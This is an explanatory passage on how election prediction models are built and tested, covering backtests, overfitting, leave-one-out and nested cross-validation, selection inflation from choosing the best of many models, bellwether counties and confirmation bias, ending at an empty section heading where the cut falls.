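# Testing election prediction models after the result is known, and why they should be tested in advance

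## How election prediction models are built and scored

An election prediction model is a rule that turns information about a coming vote into a forecast of the result. The information may be the economy's growth rate, a few hundred opinion polls or millions of social media posts. The forecast may be a share of the vote, a winner, or the probability that a candidate wins. Forecasters relied mainly on polls for most of the field's history. They began using statistical models based on economic data alongside polls in the 1970s, mostly in the United States, as Evans describes in *Evolving approaches to election forecasting* (2015).

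Researchers can test an election prediction model in two ways. In a backtest, also called retrodiction, they apply the model to past elections whose results are known. A prospective forecast is recorded before the vote and scored afterwards. Many published accuracy figures come from backtests because they are quick, while American presidential elections happen only every four years. Evans remarks that retrodiction is in many respects closer to explaining elections than to predicting them.

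### The main kinds of model

Fundamentals models predict the vote from the conditions around a campaign, such as economic growth, presidential approval and the governing party's time in office. Most rest on the theory of retrospective voting, which holds that voters reward a government for good times and punish it for bad ones. A much-used example is the "time for change" model of the political scientist Alan Abramowitz. Volkening (2022), in *A primer on data-driven modeling of complex social systems*, sets it out in this form:

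vote = α + β × approval + γ × growth + ε × incumbency

Here "vote" is the national percentage for the president's party. Regression, the usual fitting method, finds the four constants that bring the equation closest to past results. The forecaster then enters this year's approval, growth and incumbency. Such models use few variables because there are few past elections to fit them to. *Accuracy gains from conservative forecasting* (Graefe, Green and Armstrong, 2019) collected 19 published models from ten countries, and the median model used 16 elections and three explanatory variables.

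Much of the work in building a poll-based model is correcting the polls. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, describe the model they built for The Economist. It treats each poll as an estimate of support on that day and adjusts for the pollster's usual lean, for telephone or online interviewing, and for whether the pollster corrects the sample's partisan make-up. The model treats support as drifting randomly from day to day, with similar states drifting together, so a poll in one state also shifts the estimates for similar states. A fundamentals forecast supplies the starting estimate for election day, which the polls then revise. Despite these adjustments, errors in the polls can still carry through to the forecast. When fitted to 2016 after the fact, the model overestimated Hillary Clinton's support in Michigan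 and other midwestern states because the state polls had.

Social media models count how often people mention a party or candidate, or use software to sort posts into favourable and unfavourable ones (sentiment analysis). Evans wrote in 2015 that social media users are in no way a representative sample of the electorate, but that the balance of comment had so far seemed to line up with results. Each choice made before the counting starts also affects the prediction. Volkening points out that a researcher who downloads tweets about an event has already picked one platform and a set of hashtags and decided which tweets belong to the event, and that it was never fully clear how Twitter selected the tweets it supplied.

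The newest kind of election prediction model uses simulated voters. A language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A researcher can tell it to reply as a person of a stated age, place and set of views. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 backstories from real survey respondents and found that its answers varied with demographics much as human answers do. A forecaster can tally such answers like poll responses. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) also reports the main caution, from Bisbee and colleagues, that the averages can match the population's while the individual answers vary far too little. In nearly half of the statistical relationships they checked, the simulated data differed significantly from the human data.

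### A small model, step by step

Suppose an invented country has two parties and twelve past elections, and a modeller suspects that the governing party does better when the economy grows. The modeller divides the elections chronologically into three sets. The first six elections are the training set, used to fit the models. The next three are the validation set, used to choose between the fitted models. The last three are the test set, used to score the chosen model once.

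| Training election | Growth (%) | Governing party's vote (%) | Fitted rule gives (%) | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 48 | 47 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 53 | 51 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 51 | 53 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 56 | 55 | 1 |

Regression on these six elections gives the rule "vote = 47 + 2 × growth", with an average miss of 1.3 points. The modeller also fits two alternatives. One adds the government's approval rating, which reduces the average miss to 1.0 points. The other uses five variables and reduces it to zero.

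A rule with five variables has six adjustable numbers (a weight for each variable, and a constant), so it can reproduce six results exactly with almost any variables. Rainfall and the price of onions would work as well as inflation. An error of zero on those six results is therefore no evidence that the rule can predict. A rule that fits the accidents of past data is overfitted, and it does worse on new cases than on old ones. The opposite fault is a rule too simple to catch a real pattern. Volkening recommends looking for a model between the two, no more complex than the data can support.

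The validation set exposes the problem. On elections 7 to 9 the growth rule misses by 2.0 points on average, the rule with approval by 2.4 and the five-variable rule by 5.5. The modeller keeps the growth rule and opens the test set:

- In election 10, growth was 1%, so the rule gives 49%. The party won 52%, a miss of 3 points.
- In election 11, growth was 3%, so the rule gives 53%. The party won 55%, a miss of 2 points.
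- In election 12, growth was 5%, so the rule gives 57%. The party won 53%, a miss of 4 points.

The mean absolute error is the average size of these misses: (3 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 3.0 percentage points. It ignores direction because otherwise the two results above the forecast and the one below would nearly cancel, and the rule would look almost perfect. For the thirteenth election, with growth at 2.5%, the rule forecasts 52%. The modeller estimates that this forecast may be off by about 3.0 points, though three elections are little evidence for that estimate.

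Suppose the modeller dislikes the error of 3.0, replaces growth with unemployment, and gets 2.2 on the same three elections. It would be wrong to report 2.2 as the test error. The modeller would have kept growth if unemployment had done worse, so those three elections helped to choose the model, and the 2.2 partly reflects which variable happened to fit them. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that calling data a test set does not make the estimate unbiased, because bias depends on how the data are used. The remedy is to test on fresh data, and the usual advice, as in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), is to keep the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over.

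*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses simulated data to measure how much choosing a model by its test score inflates the reported accuracy. The reported accuracy was 92% when 50 models were compared on the same 200 test cases, but 86% when the model was chosen using other data and then tested once on 200 held-out cases. The difference is an example of selection inflation, the amount by which the best score among many models exceeds the chosen model's true accuracy.

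### Leaving one election out

Twelve elections are barely enough to divide into three sets, and many real models have data for only a few more. Forecasters therefore often use leave-one-out testing. They drop one election, fit the model on all the others, predict the dropped one, and repeat this for every election. With data for 2004, 2008, 2012 and 2016, for example, the forecast for 2012 comes from a model fitted on the other three years. Graefe and colleagues scored all 19 of their models this way.

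Predicting each election with a rule fitted to the others is a stricter test than measuring the fit. In the invented country, a rule fitted without training election 6 predicts 53.7% for the party, which won 56%. The error for that election grows from 1 point to 2.3 because its result no longer influences the fitted line. Over all six training elections, the mean absolute error rises from 1.3 points to 2.1.

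Even so, a leave-one-out prediction differs from a prospective forecast because it uses information that a forecaster would not have had at the time, as Graefe and colleagues acknowledge. The prediction for 2012, for example, draws on the result of 2016. The choice of variables is a bigger problem. If a modeller chose growth and approval after looking at every election, leaving one election out of the fit does not remove its influence on that choice. Forecasters had revised most of the 19 models at least once, usually after a poor forecast, so the test includes elections that had already shaped the equations.

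Economic data add a smaller difference between a backtest and a real forecast. Campbell (2008), in *Evaluating U.S. presidential election forecasts and forecasting equations*, notes that statisticians keep refining the figures for years, sometimes decades, after an election, so a backtest can easily use numbers that did not exist before the vote.

A forecast made before the result is known has none of these advantages, but forecasters can still adjust it. Evans suspects that forecasters who get a surprising number tend to revisit the model before releasing anything. This is one argument for pre-registration, which means putting the method in a dated public record beforehand.

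### Winners, vote shares and probabilities

Checking whether a forecast picked the winner is an obvious but often poor way to judge it. Evans gives an example in which a candidate wins with 51% of the vote. Model A had forecast 49%, so it picked the wrong winner but missed by only 2 points, while Model B had forecast 56%, so it picked the right winner but missed by 5. Model B does better if only winners count, but Model A is probably the better choice for anyone who wants to know how the country will vote. Campbell argues that nearly all American forecasting equations predict a vote share, so the fair way to judge them is by how far off they were.

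Some models give a probability instead, and these are commonly scored with the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over events. A lower score is better. On 1 September 2024, Lindsay and Allen, in *A Dynamic Forecast*, gave Kamala Harris a 57% chance of winning the presidency. Harris lost, so that forecast scores (0.57 − 0)² = 0.325. Suppose they had also given two other candidates chances of 80% and 60%, and both had won. Those forecasts would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The average of the three would be 0.175, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

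The score of 0.325 alone does not show that the model was bad. If the model's probabilities are right, events it gives a 57% chance should fail to happen 43% of the time. Volkening makes the same point about a candidate who wins against odds of three to one, noting that one result cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one and that forecasts mean more when judged together across many elections.

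### Compared with what?

The invented growth rule missed its three test elections by 3.0 points on average. A forecaster who ignored the economy would have done better by predicting 51% every time, the governing party's average vote in the training elections. Those predictions would have missed by 1, 4 and 2 points, an average of 2.3.

That comparison needs a baseline, a simple forecast that the model must beat. Common choices are the average of past results, the last result, and the polls. Campbell calculated three baselines for American presidential elections, using each party's share of the two-party vote in the fifteen elections from 1948 to 2004.

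| Baseline, 1948–2004 | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| Naive guess: a tie, or the governing party's average vote | 4.5 |
| Gallup polls between the conventions and Labor Day (early September) | about 4.0 |
| Gallup polls just before the election | about 2.3 |

The range between a poor forecast and a very good one is narrow. An average error of 4 points is only slightly better than the 4.5-point error of a forecaster who knew nothing about the year in question. A large academic survey that asks people after the election how they voted was off by 2.2 points on average, so an error near 2 points is about the best that asking voters has achieved. Campbell accordingly calls a forecast "quite accurate" if its error is below 2.3 points and "inaccurate" if its error is 4.0 points or more.

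The benchmarks are averages and depend on the period they cover. In 2000, Al Gore took 50.3% of the two-party vote, so a guess of a tie was off by only 0.3 points. Every major model did worse, with forecasts for Gore ranging from 50.8% to 60.3%. The five elections from 2008 to 2024 were also fairly close, and a guess of 50% would have missed the official results by only about 2 points on average. A model tested mainly on recent elections therefore has a much harder baseline to beat than 4.5 points.

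Counts of correct winners also need a baseline. Enns, Colner and colleagues state in *Understanding Biden's Exit and the 2024 Election* that their model would have picked the winner in 95% of all states since 2000. Most American states vote for the same party time after time, so the rule "same party as last time" was right in 88% of state results over the six elections from 2000 to 2020. The model beats that rule by seven percentage points, compared with 45 for coin-tossing.

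A model can beat every baseline in a backtest and still leave open how well it will predict the next election. Campbell's own model combines an early September poll with economic growth. Over the same fifteen contests, its average error on elections left out of the fit was 1.6 points, which is better than polls taken on the eve of the vote. But the forecast Campbell published before the 2000 election missed by 2.5 points. One election is too few to tell whether that was bad luck or the backtest made the model look more accurate than it was.

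## How picking the best of many models inflates its accuracy

A model's score on past elections is its true accuracy plus luck. True accuracy is the share of winners the model would predict correctly over endlessly many similar elections, and luck is the difference, up or down, due to which elections were in the test. For a model chosen in advance, luck averages zero. But a modeller who tries twenty models and keeps the top scorer has probably kept one whose score was raised by luck, which won't help it predict the next election.

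Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved this for decisions in general. Even if every estimate is unbiased, whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a discussion on a statistics blog, compares this to the "winner's curse" in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has very likely underestimated the cost.

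### From one score to the best of twenty

Suppose a model calls each winner correctly with probability p, and a modeller scores it on n elections. The typical size of the luck in that score is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that is truly 80% accurate, the standard error of its measured accuracy on 40 elections is √(0.8 × 0.2/40) = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. On 16 elections, it is 10 points.

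Now take two models that are equally good. Each one's luck averages zero, but the better of two draws is usually above zero. If luck follows the normal bell curve, the higher of two independent scores exceeds the true accuracy by 0.56 standard errors on average. With more models the excess grows:

| Equally good models tried | Average luck of the top scorer (standard errors) | Upper limit, √(2 ln k) |
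|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The upper limit takes only a few lines to derive. Call the luck of the k models Z₁ to Z_k, measured in standard errors, and call the largest of them M. For any positive number t,

e^(t × average of M) ≤ average of e^(tM) ≤ sum of the averages of e^(tZ) = k × e^(t²/2)

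The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, the second because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. The last is a standard property of the bell curve. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of M ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k). The argument does not require the models to be independent, so the limit holds for any collection of k models.

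The number of elections affects the inflation more than the number of models does, because the logarithm of the number of models grows slowly. Cutting the elections from 40 to 10 doubles the inflation, while raising the number of models from 20 to 1,000 multiplies it by about 1.7.

Suppose a modeller scores 20 models on 40 elections, and each model's true accuracy is 80%. Luck raises the top model's score by an average of 1.87 standard deviations of 6.3 points each, or 11.8 points, so the modeller will report an accuracy of about 92%. This bell-curve estimate is slightly too high because no model can get more than 40 elections right. An exact calculation gives the top model an average of 36.4 correct calls, or 91%. On new elections, its accuracy will average 80%.

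### When the models resemble each other

Real election models are rarely independent. Many use the same growth figures and the same polls, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same elections. If the scores of any two models correlate at r, each model's luck splits into two parts:

luck = √r × (luck common to all the models) + √(1 − r) × (the model's own luck)

The common part raises or lowers every score equally, so only each model's own luck affects which one comes top. That luck is √(1 − r) times the size of the total, so r = 0.75 halves the inflation in the example from 11.8 points to 5.9. The best of the 20 models then scores about 86%.

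Picking the best of twenty slight variations on one equation inflates its score much less than picking the best of twenty unrelated models. But the variations can still all benefit from the same luck. If the 40 elections happened to suit models based on economic growth, twenty variations on such a model would all look too accurate, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

### When some models really are better

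This section has so far assumed that all the models are equally good, which is the case where picking the best one inflates its score most. If one model is far better than the rest, it will usually win because it is better, and its score will need little correction. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, simulated a choice between three options with evenly spaced true values.

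| Distance between true values (standard errors) | Chance of choosing the best option | Average overstatement (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The correction fixed an error in the original simulation that had made the problem look too mild. At a distance of one standard error, the 2006 paper reported an overstatement of 0.22 instead of 0.54.

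With 40 elections, one standard error is 6.3 points of accuracy, so election models would have to differ by about 13 points, or two standard errors, before the overstatement became small. With 16 elections, they would have to differ by 20 points.

It can still be reasonable to pick the top scorer, but it is a mistake to report its winning score as its accuracy. In the simulation, the top scorer is the best option more than half the time once the true values are a standard error apart.

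*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* sets out a Bayesian correction that pulls a model's score back towards the average of all the candidates. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 models average 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, while luck has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The share of a model's lead over the average that reflects real quality is then 3²/(3² + 6.3²), or about 18%. A model that scored 92% has a lead of 12 points, of which about 2 are real, so the best estimate of its accuracy is about 82%. However, the modeller has to estimate the 3-point figure, and a few dozen elections provide very little information about it.

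### Perfect records by chance

Luck alone can produce a perfect record. Suppose 1,000 people each call ten elections by tossing a coin. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that nobody does is (1023/1024)^1000, or about 38%, so the chance that at least one person has a perfect record is about 62%. Anyone who does would still have only a 50% chance of calling the eleventh election correctly.

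American journalists have been running a version of this experiment for decades. A bellwether is a county that has voted for the winning presidential candidate many times in a row, and reporters like to visit such places before an election to learn how the country will vote. Grofman and Chen (2022), in *Bellwether counties are mostly a matter of chance*, calculated how many there would be if every county tossed a coin. With roughly 3,600 counties they would expect 28 to match the winner in seven elections out of seven, and another 197 to miss only once. (The United States has closer to 3,100 counties, which would make it 24 with a perfect record.)

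The 2020 election was a real test of bellwether counties. *Reconsidering Bellwether Locations in U.S. Presidential Elections* (Gimpel, Reeves and Trende, 2022) reports that 19 counties had backed every winner from 1980 to 2016, and that 18 of them voted for the loser in 2020. The other, Clallam County in Washington State, ended its streak in 2024 by voting for Kamala Harris by 52% to 44%, according to *Clallam trending toward more blue* (Peninsula Daily News, 2025).

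These numbers do not quite fit independent coin tosses. Coin tosses would have produced about three counties with ten correct results in a row, but there were 19. About half of such counties would then have missed the next election, but nearly all did. Both differences are what one would expect if the counties were similar and tended to vote the same way, so that they were lucky together for ten elections and then almost all wrong in the next.

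Gimpel and colleagues also found that, over the whole period from 1932 to 2020, a county that had picked ten winners in a row was only about 3 percentage points more likely than other counties to pick the next one.

They did find one kind of record that carries over, which is closeness to the national vote. Counties that had come within 2.5 points of it in both 2012 and 2016 had an estimated 47% chance of doing so again in 2020, against 2% for other counties. That difference is large and real, but even the counties with a perfect record had less than an even chance of extending it. An earlier study by Edward Tufte and Richard Sun found a similar drop. Of 35 counties that had stayed within 2.5 points through eight elections, 14 did so in the ninth. Tufte (2008), in *Data mining coincidences*, repeats their verdict that such counties were "spectacular in their postdictions" but no reliable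 guide to the next election.

### Two million models made of weather

A computer can test far more models than there are counties. The economist Gary Smith describes such a search in Mind Matters' *Election Models*. He tried to "predict" the presidential vote in the ten elections from 1980 to 2016 using the high and low temperatures on election day in 25 American cities, which gave him 50 series of numbers. His software tried all 2,118,760 combinations of five series.

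The set Smith kept used temperatures in Burlington, Cody, Dover, Elkins and Pocatello. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual vote, where 1 is a perfect match. Smith then applied the same equation to the ten elections from 1940 to 1976, which the search had not included. Smith gives no error figure for those years but describes the result as awful.

A correlation of 0.94 is unimpressive for a regression that fits five variables to ten results. Even if all five variables are pure noise, the typical correlation is about 0.75, and about one set in twenty reaches 0.94 without any searching. Two million tries should produce a correlation much closer to 1, so the demonstration understates what a determined search could do.

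Smith also built a model with nine temperature series from cities chosen for their nice names. It matched all ten elections exactly, as any nine variables would, but it predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would get minus 11% of the vote in 1940. This is the same overfitting as in the invented country's five-variable rule. Searching through five-variable sets adds a separate problem, because readers can't tell from the published equation that two million others were tried and dropped.

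People are more likely to believe a chance correlation between election results and an economic variable than one with the weather in Pocatello, because the economic one is easier to explain. Armarium Interreta's *How to Create Your Own Highly-Accurate Election Forecasting Model*, a satirical guide using Australian federal elections, recommends collecting every available measure of the economy and trying every pair until one fits. The resulting model "predicted" the 2019 result, which the polls had missed, and all its terms passed the usual test of statistical significance. It also implied that governments lose votes when the economy grows just before an election, though the guide points out that anyone can find a plausible-sounding reason for that afterwards.

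### Why leaving one election out does not cure it

Leave-one-out testing works well for a single model fixed in advance, but it doesn't prevent the inflation that comes from picking the best of many. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) notes that its estimate of a model's accuracy is almost unbiased, meaning that the estimate is nearly right on average over many possible sets of elections. On the one set we have, each model's leave-one-out score is still affected by luck, so a modeller who keeps the model with the lowest leave-one-out error is still selecting for luck. If Smith had ranked the two million weather models by leave-one-out error, the winner would have had a small leave-one-out error too.

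The same calculation works for vote-share forecasts. Suppose a modeller uses leave-one-out to test 20 models on 16 elections, and each model has a true mean absolute error of 3.0 points. If the misses follow a bell curve, the standard error of the average miss is about 0.57 points. The best of the 20 will show an error of about 2.0 points if the models are independent, or about 2.5 if they are correlated at r = 0.75. Campbell's threshold for a "quite accurate" forecast was 2.3 points, so testing 20 such models can be enough for one to score below that threshold, even when each test is done properly.

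Cawley and Talbot measured the problem on real data, using programs that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without heart disease. They compared a simple version of one method with a flexible version that had a separate setting for every variable, and tuned both to minimise a leave-one-out error. On the heart data, the flexible version had the better leave-one-out score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but it got 22.8% of the separate test cases wrong, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. The extra settings had given the tuning more ways to fit chance patterns in the 170 training cases.

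In another simulation, they measured the error at each step of the tuning, averaging over 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases each. The cross-validation error (calculated like leave-one-out, but dropping a quarter of the cases at a time) fell at every step. The true error fell for the first 30 or 40 steps and then began to rise, so a modeller who looked only at the cross-validation error would have kept tuning while the model got worse.

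Leave-one-out testing can't detect this inflation because the choice of model isn't repeated each time an election is left out. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* makes the same point about variables chosen once on all the data.

### Nested cross-validation

The direct repair is to repeat the choice as well as the fit. This is nested cross-validation, and with 16 elections and 20 candidate models it goes as follows:

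1. Set one election aside.
2. On the other 15, run the whole contest: compute a leave-one-out error for each of the 20 models and keep the one with the lowest.
3. Fit that model to the 15 elections and predict the one set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the 16 elections and average the 16 misses.

This takes about 4,800 fits, which is trivial for a computer. The election set aside has no influence on which model is chosen to predict it, so a model can't be chosen because it happened to predict that election well. The chosen model may differ between rounds, so the final figure measures the accuracy of the whole procedure of trying these 20 models and keeping the best, rather than that of any single model.

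Cawley and Talbot compared the two approaches on 13 datasets. In every dataset, choosing the settings once on all the data gave a lower error than choosing them again in each round. The gap ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. There were only two settings to tune, and most datasets had hundreds of cases, whereas an election modeller usually has more choices to make and about 16 cases.

For elections, nested cross-validation removes most of the bias but not the noise. If the procedure's true error is 3.0 points, its score on 16 elections could easily fall anywhere from 1.9 to 4.1. The method also repeats only the choices written into the program, so, like leave-one-out, it misses the effect of choosing which models to compare after seeing the election results. The next section covers choices of this kind, most of which are unrecorded. A modeller who dislikes the nested score and tries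 another list of models is again selecting by score, which reintroduces bias.

### The reusable holdout

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) also insist that a test set should be used "once and only once". Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, looked for a safe way to relax this rule.

They first showed what happens when an analyst uses test data to help choose a model's variables. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a label decided by a coin toss, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a model and scored it on the test set. The reported accuracy was over 63%, so using the test cases to help pick the variables had added 13 points,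 even though there were 10,000 cases. They add that cross-validation would not have helped, because it too would have used the same data to choose the variables and judge the result.

Their solution places a program between the analyst and the test set. When the analyst asks how well a model does, the program compares the model's scores on the training data and the test data. If the two are close, within about 4 points in the experiment, it returns the training score, and the analyst learns almost nothing new about the test cases. If they are further apart, it returns the test score with a little random noise added. The analyst can find out that a model has overfitted, but can't learn enough about individual test cases to fit them. With this program, the analyst in the coin-toss experiment no longer got a falsely high accuracy.

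The guarantee needs a large test set. *The Generic Holdout* describes the number of questions that can be answered safely as growing with the square of the number of cases, which allows many questions with 10,000 cases but is little help with eight. With 10,000 test cases, one case moves the score by a hundredth of a percentage point, and noise of about one point hides it. If a modeller keeps back eight elections out of 16, one election moves the score by 12.5 points. Noise of one point would not hide that change, and noise large enough to hide it would make the score useless.

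*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a companion paper, points out that analysts share and reuse datasets. American presidential elections since 1948 are an extreme case, because anyone who models them already knows the results, so no program can withhold those results from the modeller.

### Averaging instead of choosing

One way to avoid the inflation that comes from picking the best model is to average the models' forecasts instead. Cawley and Talbot recommend this for very small datasets, where the problem is worst. They prefer a Bayesian version, which averages over all the possible settings and weights each one by how plausible it is. A simpler version gives the 20 forecasts equal weight.

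An equal average has no top scorer, so its backtest contains no selection inflation from choosing among the 20. It also tends to be more accurate than its members. If each model's misses have a typical size σ and any two models' misses correlate at r, the typical miss of the average of k models is

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/k)

With r = 0.75 and k = 20, this is 0.87σ, so if twenty models each miss by 3.0 points, their average would miss by about 2.6. Adding more models hardly helps, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. Even with infinitely many models, the typical miss cannot fall below √0.75, or about 0.87, of a single model's.

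Averaging can reintroduce selection bias if the averaged settings were tuned on data that is later used for testing. Cawley and Talbot examined a widely used shortcut in which researchers tuned a method on five splits of the data and used the median setting for every test. The shortcut lowered one method's reported error on the heart data from 16.7% to 15.7%. It also gave that method a statistically significant lead over two rivals, but the lead disappeared when the method was tuned afresh for each test.

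When election forecasts are averaged, selection inflates their apparent accuracy mainly through the choice of which models to include. If twenty models are included because they fitted past elections, their results on those elections will somewhat overstate their accuracy, and so will the results of their average. Giving better-performing models more weight causes a milder form of the same problem, since 16 elections are too few to tell which models deserve it. Equal weights avoid the weighting problem, but the average's accuracy still has to be measured on the same 16 elections.

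### Many teams, one remembered winner

The best score among 20 models is inflated by the same amount whether one modeller tries all 20 or 20 modellers try one each. Suppose 20 teams each build a single model, test it properly and publish the score. No team has done anything wrong, but if newspapers then write about the best of the 20, their readers see a score inflated by about 6 to 12 points, for models that are truly 80% accurate and tested on 40 elections. *A note on the appearance of wisdom in large bureaucratic organizations* (Deutsch and Madow, 1961) similarly suggested that, in a large enough organisation, chance alone may give some manager a record of wise decisions.

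This kind of selection affects genuine forecasts as well as backtests. Suppose 50 teams each have an independent 80% chance of naming the winner, and all publish before the vote. After five elections, about 16 of them will have a perfect record (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). Each of the 16 can truthfully advertise five correct advance predictions out of five, but still has a 20% chance of being wrong next time. Publishing in advance prevents teams from changing their forecasts after the result, but people can still be misled by a perfect record if they overlook the other 34 teams.

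Forecasters who do badly also have reasons to drop out. In the Washington Examiner's *Picking a Winner, After the Fact*, the journalist Ira Carnahan compared election models with mutual funds. Fund companies close their worst funds or merge them into better ones, so the funds still open have a better average record than all the funds investors once bought. Carnahan cites the political scientist Michael Lewis-Beck, who with various co-authors used three different election models, in 1988, 1992 and 1996. Carnahan adds that such changes are normal and are how models are supposed to improve.

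That is a fair defence of changing a model, but it makes the model's track record hard to interpret. A model can also change while keeping its name. After the 2008 election, Helmut Norpoth added the South Carolina primary to a model that had previously relied on New Hampshire's, and Mind Matters (2024) observes that this addition would have improved the 2008 forecast.

To correct a famous model's record for selection, we need to know k, the number of models originally tried. If 20 models guess by coin toss, the chance that at least one calls ten elections in a row correctly is about 2%. With 1,000 models, it is more likely than not that at least one will. Publications give the winner's score but usually omit k, because abandoned models are seldom published.

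## How knowing the result steers an analyst's choices

An analyst who fits only one model and reports the work fully and accurately may still get a score that is too high, because knowing who won affects many small decisions in the analysis. Nobody counts these decisions, so the inflation can't be calculated with the formula for selection inflation, which requires the number of models tried.

Knowing the result steers an analyst's choices mainly through confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, accept and remember evidence for what one already believes, and to question contrary evidence harder. Modellers usually believe that their model works. In a backtest, they already know the result, so they can see at once which outputs support that belief.

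### Checking stops when the answer looks right

Particle physicists noticed this habit in their own work. In *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, Barlow describes how experimenters commonly compare a result with accepted theory or with other experiments. If it disagrees, they look for a bug, probably find one, and keep fixing things until the agreement is acceptable. Barlow writes that their mistake is to stop looking because the numbers agree, instead of when they honestly believe that all the substantial biases are accounted for.

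The same thing can happen in an election backtest. Suppose a model, run without mistakes, would give the governing party 51% in an election it won with 54%, an error of 3 points. But the modeller's spreadsheet contains two mistakes. A mistyped growth figure adds 2 points to the forecast, and a poll entered twice subtracts 2. The mistakes cancel out, so the first output is still 51%. Because this is 3 points below the result, the modeller starts checking.

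If the modeller finds the duplicate poll first, removing it raises the forecast to 53%. That is only a point from the result, so the modeller moves on and the mistyped growth figure stays in. If the modeller finds the growth figure first, correcting it lowers the forecast to 49%. That is 5 points from the result, so the modeller keeps looking, finds the duplicate poll too, and ends up back at 51%.

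Every correction here was right, but the reported miss is 1 point in one case and 3 in the other. If both cases are equally likely, the average reported miss is 2 points, while the model's real miss is 3. When the analyst forecasts the next election, there will be no result to check against, so any mistakes still in the spreadsheet will affect the forecast unnoticed.

Barlow gives two signs that this has happened in physics. Some published values of particle properties drifted a long way over the years, but never by more than one standard deviation at a time. A set of measurements from two accelerators also agreed with each other, and with theory, far better than would be expected from their stated errors. This evidence is indirect, and overcautious error estimates could also produce the second pattern.

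Researchers may also spend more effort tuning their own method than tuning the baselines it has to beat, as Hofman and colleagues point out. A forecaster who spends a month improving a new model and an afternoon on the polling average will probably find that the new model does better.

### Awkward elections and reasons found later

In the invented country, the growth rule did worse than the baseline of 51% on the three test elections, with an average miss of 3.0 points against 2.3. Its worst miss was 4 points in election 12, when growth was 5%. Suppose the modeller looks into that year and learns that the boom came from a single new oil field, so most voters never felt it. That is a sensible reason to leave the election out. Without it, the rule and the baseline both have an average miss of 2.5 points.

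The oil field may have mattered, but the modeller looked for something odd about election 12 only because the model had missed it. If the party had won 57% that year, nobody would have asked where the growth came from. Most elections have something unusual, such as a war, a scandal or a strong third candidate, so a modeller who wants a reason to exclude one can usually find it.

The psychologist Norbert Kerr named a closely related practice in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". It means presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. A modeller is HARKing if they now write that "growth matters only when it is widely shared" and report that past elections confirm this.

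Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes twelve harms that Kerr attributed to the practice. An idea isn't false because someone thought of it late, and the theory about shared growth could be a good one. But a forecaster can't test the theory on the elections that suggested it.

### The garden of forking paths

Knowing the result can influence an analyst's choices even if they run only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) explain that a researcher who looks at the data and then runs a single, reasonable analysis might have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. Gelman and Loken think this is what usually happens. Researchers criticised for it think they are being accused of "fishing", which means running many tests and reporting the best. They truthfully deny that, but wrongly conclude that their result is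 as good as one from an analysis fixed in advance.

Gelman and Loken use the example of a study of the 2012 American election, which reported that ovulation made single women more likely to vote for Barack Obama and married women more likely to vote for Mitt Romney. The researchers' theory predicted some such effect, but Gelman and Loken argue that a similar story would have explained the opposite pattern, or an effect in all women together, just as well. The theory allowed many findings, and the data determined which one the researchers tested.

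A modeller who says a model is 85% accurate is making a claim about other elections, so it matters what the modeller would have done if the past had been different. It may seem unfair to criticise people for analyses they never ran, and Gelman and Loken admit that this sounds odd. They reply that a significance test is itself a statement about data that might have turned up and didn't, and the same reasoning applies to backtests.

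Choosing a model after looking at the results can inflate its score as much as scoring every model and keeping the best. Suppose a modeller plots growth and presidential approval against 16 past results, sees that growth lines up better, and fits only the growth model. Suppose also that the two models are independent and both truly 80% accurate. If the glance at the plot picks the better fit as reliably as a calculation would, the growth model's score will be too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, or 5.6 percentage points, even though the modeller scored only one model. With ten yes-or-no decisions of this kind, the modeller could have ended up with any of 1,024 models.

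Gelman and Loken add that none of this would be a huge problem if effects and samples were large and measurements were precise. Election models, however, have samples of only a dozen or two elections.

### Five answers from one poll

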